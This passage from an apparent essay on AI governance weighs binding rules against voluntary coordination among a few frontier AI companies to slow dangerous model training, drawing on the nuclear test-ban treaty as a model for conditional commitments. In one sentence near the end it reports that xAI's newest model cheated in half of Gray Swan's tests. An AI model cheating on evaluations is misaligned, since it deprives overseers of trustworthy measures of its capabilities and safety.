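One conclusion to draw from a company like xAI is that only binding rules will work. A voluntary slowdown lasts only as long as its least committed important member supports it, and xAI has shown that a developer can break a voluntary promise without much penalty. Several signatories of the July statement reasoned this way about the industry as a whole. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that "we can't do this unless everyone does". A colleague, Francesca Surraco, wrote that the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments alone.

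In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their position as well as everyone's safety, whereas binding government rules would at least come from someone other than the company that is ahead.

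The best argument against waiting for a rule that binds everybody is that waiting gives each holdout a veto. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, cannot enter into force until every state on a set list has ratified it. When the Arms Control Association (2023) appealed to a conference of the treaty's members 27 years later, eight of those states still had not ratified it, so the treaty did not fully bind any country legally.

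Countries had nevertheless almost stopped nuclear testing. *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* credits the treaty with a worldwide norm against tests and describes an actual moratorium that faces new dangers. China stopped testing and signed the treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it, so it is a holdout on paper that has mostly behaved like a member. xAI is closer to a member on paper that has mostly behaved like a holdout.

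A norm against training dangerous models would be harder to sustain than the norm against nuclear testing. Seismographs around the world detect nuclear explosions, but a company can train a model without outsiders noticing, so a norm on training would need inspectors or some technical way to see what the computers in large data centres are doing. States that stopped testing could also keep the weapons they already had, whereas an AI developer that stops training such models may lose its business.

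### A few capable companies

The other conclusion is that a handful of developers could make a useful start, and that waiting for everyone is an excuse, since there will always be some company that has not agreed. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the July statement, thinks the United States and China would be enough, along with the countries they could persuade, and that coordination doesn't need to begin globally. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks coordination among American laboratories could be straightforward, and worries much more about a race with China.

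OpenAI has also shown that a company can pause model training for a while without waiting for xAI or anyone else. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the pause, Axios reports. OpenAI was still among the leaders afterwards, but the breach gave it an urgent reason of its own, so the pause is not evidence that it would stop for a more distant danger.

There may have been a wider lull that summer. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote on 19 August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, though he noted that no formal agreement existed. The government's restrictions could explain much of the lull. At least one developer had kept going, as xAI had released Grok 4.6 the week before Siegler wrote.

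The main problem with relying on a few companies is that they can delay only briefly. Two months may be enough to fix a known flaw in a model or to let software firms repair the security holes the model has found, but it is probably not enough to solve a hard research problem. For a longer delay, the group has to include xAI, and for one much beyond six months it also has to include the best Chinese developers.

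If three careful companies slow down until xAI catches up, the next dangerous capability may first appear at a developer whose newest model cheated in half of Gray Swan's tests. The three could avoid this by returning to full speed while still slightly ahead, but they would then gain less time than their full lead would allow. Or they could use the time to persuade the government to pass binding rules that also restrain xAI, and the length of the slowdown would then depend on how fast legislators work.

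The test-ban treaty suggests one way to bring in reluctant companies. The Arms Control Association argues that no state has a reason to wait for others to ratify, because the treaty binds no one until all the holdouts have joined. AI developers could use the same condition with far fewer required signatories. Each would promise to slow down once, say, every American developer within six months of the frontier had made the same promise and accepted the same inspectors. Anthropic could sign without the risk of slowing down while xAI kept going, and Musk would have to accept or refuse specific terms.

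Any company on the list could still block the agreement, as the eight states have blocked the treaty. The others could set a deadline, then begin the slowdown without the holdout at whatever pace the smaller lead allowed. Amodei has since worked on both approaches at once. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation alongside steps Anthropic has already taken voluntarily.
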